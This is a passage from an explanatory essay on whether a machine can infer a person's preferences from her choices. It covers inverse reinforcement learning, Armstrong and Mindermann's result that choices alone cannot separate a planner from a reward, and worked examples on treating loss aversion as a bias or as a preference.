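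| Assume near-optimal planning and calculate it exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted the agent's moves best learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. It obtained 2.6% of the reward for all 12 kinds of agent, which suggests that the network's model of planning accounted for the behavior and left the inferred rewards nearly arbitrary. Exact planning had the lowest predictive accuracy, partly because several moves were often equally good, but it recovered the reward almost perfectly because its assumption was right for this agent. When the agent's moves were noisy, the same method obtained only 8.7% of the reward.

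### An explicit rule or an opaque predictor

An opaque choice predictor is hard to use in Bayes' rule. Centaur, for example, has no input for a person's preferences, so a machine cannot use it to predict how she would choose if 100 were worth 190 to her. The machine could forecast that she will probably gamble and then gamble for her, but this would copy any bias along with her preferences. Copying is enough for imitation, which, as Skalse and Abate note, doesn't require the inferred reward to match what the person really wants. To train a network that takes preferences as an input, researchers would need many people whose preferences they already knew.

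An explicit rule can have separate terms for utility and probability. The machine can then infer the utilities from her choices and use the true 10% instead of the weight when it decides for her. Researchers can also check an equation directly for log-concavity. But an explicit form is not enough by itself. For example, the equations of the mixture of theories don't show which of its two utility functions represents what a person wants.

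An opaque predictor is still useful for checking the explicit rule, as in scientific regret minimization. Where the predictor forecasts choices much better than the rule does, the machine should assign less confidence to the preferences it inferred from those choices.

### How sure the machine needs to be

Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a rule's form matters more than the exact values of its parameters. The form must also hold in the setting where the machine acts. Suppose researchers discover the weighting rule in online gambles, but people in the machine's setting treat 10% as 10%. Someone with a taste for risk, to whom 100 is worth 190, will gamble 67% of the time. A machine that corrects for weighting will wrongly infer that 100 is worth only 100 to her. It will take the 12 instead of the gamble, which leaves her 7 worse off on her own scale each time.

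A person's parameters should also be stable across tasks, because a machine may learn about her in one task and act for her in another. The learning rates that Eckstein and colleagues measured varied too much between tasks to be used this way. If researchers know only the population's average γ, the machine should allow for differences between people instead of using the average as her γ.

When several rules remain plausible, the machine can average over them:

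P(preferences | choices) = Σ P(preferences | choices, rule) × P(rule | choices)

The sum runs over the candidate rules. The second factor depends on how plausible a rule was beforehand and how well it predicts the choices. In the example, both rules can predict 67%, so the choices don't favor either. Suppose other experiments make the weighting rule 80% likely. If 12 is worth 12 under both rules, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 19 = 11.8, and the machine takes the 12. If the weighting rule were 75% likely, the gamble would be worth 12.25 and the machine would take the gamble.

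With a decision this close, the machine would do better to ask her to make another choice, such as between 45 for sure and a 50% chance of 100. Someone with the taste for risk would gamble about 94% of the time, and a money-seeker who weights probabilities about 50% of the time, so ten answers would usually be enough to tell them apart. One difficulty with asking is that people sometimes form a preference only while answering, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes.

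Averaging over several rules protects only against errors that those rules cover. The observer that allowed for hyperbolic discounting averaged over two rules but could still have misjudged Alice if she had delayed because she underestimated how long the paper would take. A rule that describes her wrongly can also gain too much weight in the average by predicting slightly better, as in the case of the 99 boring days. And even if her answers show that she gives a 10% chance a weight of 19%, they do not show that she would consider this a mistake.

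## Can choices alone separate a bias from a preference?

Someone who gives a 10% chance a weight of 19%, or who gives extra weight to losses, may or may not consider this a mistake. Suppose she can accept or decline an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, which has an expected payoff of 25. If losses count double in her choices, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25, and with η = 0.1 the softmax rule predicts that she will accept it only 8% of the time. She may simply want money and exaggerate losses when she chooses, in which case a machine acting for her should accept. But losing 100 may be as bad for her as winning 200 would be good, in which case the machine should decline.

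The bias and preference interpretations of loss aversion share one equation, so they give the same prediction for every gamble, and more choices between gambles would not show which is right. The square-root curve and the decision weight of 0.393, by contrast, were different equations, so raising the prize to 200 could separate them.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all her skill, biases and limitations. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her behavior π if p(R) = π. To separate this problem from a lack of data, they assume that the observer already knows what she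 would do in every situation.

They then prove that every possible reward function is compatible with π by choosing a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. If the reward is zero for everything, the pair describes a person who wants nothing but still behaves as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs *degenerate*. Another degenerate pair has a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

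For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) is another pair that produces the same behavior as (p, R). For example, a perfect maximizer of one reward acts exactly like a perfect minimizer of its negative.

If we ignore the 8% and say that she always declines the gamble, all of these pairs fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a machine serving that want would do |
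|---|---|---|
| Money | Doubles losses, then picks the option that looks better | Accept |
| Money, with losses mattering twice as much | Picks the better option | Decline |
| To have less money | Doubles the appeal of losses, then picks the option that looks worse | Decline, and give her money away |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses | Anything |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Picks what she wants most | Decline |
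| To avoid whatever she in fact does | Picks what she wants least | Accept |

A machine that chooses the wrong pair can fall far short of the most reward it could have obtained. This shortfall is called regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to point out that, whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with the person's behavior gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

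Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity even when researchers know the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, even with unlimited data, behavior in one environment determines a person's rewards only up to potential shaping. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments guarantees that the inferred reward will transfer to new ones. If the planner is also unknown, though, the pairs in the table fit her behavior in every environment.

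### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

The wants in the last four rows of the table sound absurd next to a plain desire for money, and an obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that produces the pair. Their argument that this fails has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R).
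2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The program now produces her behavior π.
3. Add an instruction that turns π into a degenerate pair, for example by making π the planner's only output and setting every reward to zero.

The added instructions are short, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where c is the most that such conversions can add to a program's length. Since turning a pair upside down is also a short instruction, and doing it twice restores the original,

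|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

Both bounds assume a programming language in which c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann do not calculate c for any language, and they acknowledge that someone could rig a language so that the intended pair is a single symbol and every other pair is enormously long.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how large this error is for chocolate and for wine, whereas a planner that follows a fixed list of responses has no errors to specify.

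A serious objection to the conjecture is that the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest description of her behavior. If people really do choose by pursuing goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program that generates their choices might do the same. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, because it adds something to that program. A similar conjecture about physics would imply that we should replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens.

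The objection does not affect the bound on the upside-down pair, because replacing "pick the largest" with "pick the smallest" and changing the sign of every reward barely changes the program's length.

A small difference in length could still matter. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the odds about 1,000 to 1. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually outweigh any fixed number of bits. Here both pairs predict every choice, so more data never change the odds set by the language. Someone who picks a language with a short command for "largest" and none for "smallest" has in effect assumed that people pursue what they want.

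Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Penalizing slow programs does not remove the degenerate pairs, because a program that directly produces π runs about as fast as any other. Penalizing complexity only in the reward favors the explanation that the person wants nothing, and penalizing it only in the planner favors the explanation that she wants to do whatever she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can derive these from behavior alone. They still think the problem may be solvable, because people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. People must therefore already share such assumptions, and a few of them may be enough.

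### Is loss aversion a mistake?

An automated search that scores models by their predictions might well find that people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. Further experiments could show that this doubling happens at a particular step in the brain. The model would then explain how people choose, but it would not show whether the doubling is an error. The model's form would not show this either, because a programmer can put the doubling in a function called "utility" or in a later step called "distortion" without changing any prediction.

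One argument for calling loss aversion a bias is that reference points move easily. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, note that changing the reference point often reverses people's preferences. Suppose the woman in the example has just received 100. If the machine describes the gamble as winning 150 or losing 100, she will accept it 8% of the time. If it describes the same choice as keeping 100 or taking an even chance of 250 or nothing, she may see no losses. She would then value the gamble at 125, compared with a certain 100, and accept it 92% of the time. The final amounts are the same under both descriptions, so it is hard to see how both responses could serve her equally well.

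Loss aversion is also expensive when small gambles recur. If she declines 100 independent gambles of this kind, she gives up 2,500 on average, although accepting them all would have carried only about a 2% chance of a net loss.

The case for calling it a preference is that people feel their losses. If losing 100 would upset her as much as winning 200 would please her, the upset is part of the outcome, and a machine that ignores it leaves out something she cares about. Even her sensitivity to wording could be reasonable if the wording changes what she expects to have, and so how disappointed she will be. The sum over 100 gambles also doesn't show that she is wrong to decline a single one.

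She could also be partly mistaken. If losses feel 1.5 times as bad to her as gains feel good, but she expects them to feel twice as bad, then half of the extra weight is a preference and half is an error. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 150 = 0 to her, so the machine could accept or refuse it. Her choices would be the same in all three cases.

### Tasks in which the goal is known

Researchers can get around the theorem by studying tasks where they already know what people want. If everyone prefers more money to less, someone who picks a stochastically dominated gamble has made a mistake. Researchers can then measure how often people make such mistakes, as they have with the dominated gambles in choices13k.

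This adds a reward that does not come from the choices, but dominated gambles cannot show whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. Someone who counts every loss double still prefers a smaller loss to a larger one, so she has no reason to choose a dominated gamble. People choose dominated gambles out of inattention or confusion, which hardly anyone would call preferences.

A better test might ask people to choose gambles for a company that wants the highest expected profit. If they understood the instruction and still declined an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, their loss aversion would be an error in that task. To conclude that it is also an error when they choose for themselves, researchers would have to assume that the same process produces both choices. People might exaggerate the company's losses by mistake but dislike their own for good reason.

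Machine-learning researchers have used known goals on a larger scale. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can generally infer both a reward and a planner from behavior. They train a neural network on examples of behavior labeled with the true reward, so that it learns to predict the reward directly, without a model of the planner. Given enough data, this method approaches the best possible inference, and it scored close to the maximum on the simulated tasks that Shah and colleagues had used.

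The method has to be trained on the same kind of behavior it will be used on, and someone has to label the training choices with rewards. The network will learn to treat loss aversion as a bias if researchers label loss-averse choices with plain money as the reward, and as a preference if they use a reward in which losses count double.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees which slot machines a person plays but not what the machines pay out. Suppose a machine pays out 80% of the time, and the person registers 90% of the wins and mistakes 10% of the losses for wins. She then perceives wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the time, so she plays exactly as an unbiased person would if the machine paid out 74% of the time. The observer therefore can't tell her from an unbiased person playing machines whose payout rates are all adjusted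 in this way.

Biechy and colleagues prove that interventions can identify a different bias, where the surer a person is that a machine is good, the more she ignores its failures. The observer makes her favorite machine fail many times in a row. If she was confident enough in it at the start, she will probably keep playing it, while an unbiased person will switch. The method can fail for a bias that does not depend on beliefs. For example, a person who misses some wins but notices every failure will see a run of forced failures just as an unbiased person does.

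These proofs assume that both people want payouts and that the observer knows the form of the possible bias. Without those assumptions, someone who keeps playing the failing machine might just enjoy playing it. Biechy and colleagues' interventions and Schwarzer and colleagues' training method both still need a normative assumption, which enters through the payouts in the first case and the labels in the second.

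### What people endorse on reflection

Researchers could also show the person that she declined the gamble under one description and accepted it under another, explain the long-run cost, and ask which choice she stands by. Her answer would add her own judgment of which choice was a mistake, which the choices themselves did not contain.

Such judgments are not always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If a person's judgment depends on which argument she hears last, someone has to decide under what conditions her judgment counts. What she says is also behavior, so the theorem covers it too. An observer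 who trusts her answer assumes that she reports her considered preferences and that these should override her earlier choices.

Letting people choose which of their own choices should count leads to the same difficulty. Suppose someone picks fruit over cake when she orders a day ahead, but cake over fruit at the table. She could decide in advance which choice should count, but she would be making that decision before she is at the table. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, discuss reversals of this kind and reject the idea that a higher-level choice can settle them. If a choice about choices deserves special authority, then so does a choice about that choice, and there is no natural place to stop.

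### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to judge what is better for a person without first working out what she really wants. In their terms, she *unambiguously* chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. She makes each choice under *ancillary conditions*, such as the wording, the default option or the time of day. These may affect what she chooses, but the person evaluating her welfare treats them as irrelevant to how good the options are. If she chooses x over y under some conditions and y over x under others, the method leaves the two unranked.

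To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that a person made without correctly understanding her options, and they allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience to show that she misunderstood. In their example, someone chooses x when she hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that she is blind, we should go by the choice of x. They call a choice a mistake if it was made under suspect conditions and contradicts her choices under other conditions. American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car clearly make a mistake, since they would not step out if they noticed the traffic.

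This adds evidence about whether she understood the options, and it assumes that choices made with understanding deserve respect. It works less well for loss aversion, because someone can understand that she might lose 100 and still decline the bet. If she declines under every description, the method treats her loss aversion as a preference. But it gives no answer if she understands both descriptions, yet accepts when the bet is described in final amounts and declines when it is described in losses. Bernheim and Rangel say of a similar conflict, between choices made at different times, that "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

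Their definition also needs some adjustment to work with choice models that use the softmax rule. That rule gives every option some chance of being chosen, so strictly speaking nobody unambiguously chooses anything. Researchers would need a cutoff, such as choosing x at least 90% of the time, and setting it would require another judgment.

### Evidence about process

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so it might help to look at how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls to stay in the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confident manner that his cards are better. The two rewards are exact opposites here. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and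 not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar division in philosophy. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from her behavior, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about her. Approaches like Lewis's have gradually replaced the behaviorist ones.

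Process evidence can therefore rule out pairs that fit all of a person's choices, for instance by showing that she does not follow a fixed list of responses. But the inference about Alice works only if we know that one part of her decision process represents the chance of winning and another represents what she wants. A program's variable names suggest this, though they may be misleading, and a brain has no variable names.

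Whether loss aversion counts as a bias or a preference would depend on what researchers found. If a woman remembered a possible loss of 100 as 200, nearly everyone would call that a mistake. If she remembered it correctly but felt dread at the thought of it, the dread could be a distortion of her judgment or an accurate forecast of how she would feel. Measuring her reaction to actual losses would help tell these apart, but only for someone who already accepts that a loss is bad because of how it feels.

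### When the answer makes no difference

A machine can sometimes make the right choice for a person without determining whether her loss aversion is a bias. If it is offered an even chance of winning a prize or losing 100 on her behalf, it should accept when the prize is above 100 if she values money at face value, or above 200 if losses really matter twice as much to her as gains. The answers differ only for prizes between 100 and 200, so it should ask her about those gambles or let her choose.

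Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, apply this approach to pensions. Many German workers retire exactly at the official "normal" retirement age, which seems to serve as a reference point, so that retiring later feels like a loss of leisure. Reck and Seibold treat whether this loss aversion is a bias as a normative judgment that the analyst must make, and they calculate a policy's effect under each answer.

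In their 2023 draft, Reck and Seibold found that, in a simple model of loss aversion, raising the retirement age by a year would improve welfare whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. If it is a bias, the change discourages people from retiring too early. If it is a preference, people feel less of a loss because they compare their leisure with a lower standard. The benefit could disappear at some point if people are also averse to losses of income. The case for paying people more to retire later depends more on whether loss aversion is a bias. Large payments are justified if it is, because they correct a mistake. If it is a preference, the benefits are much smaller, and payments that are too large reduce welfare.
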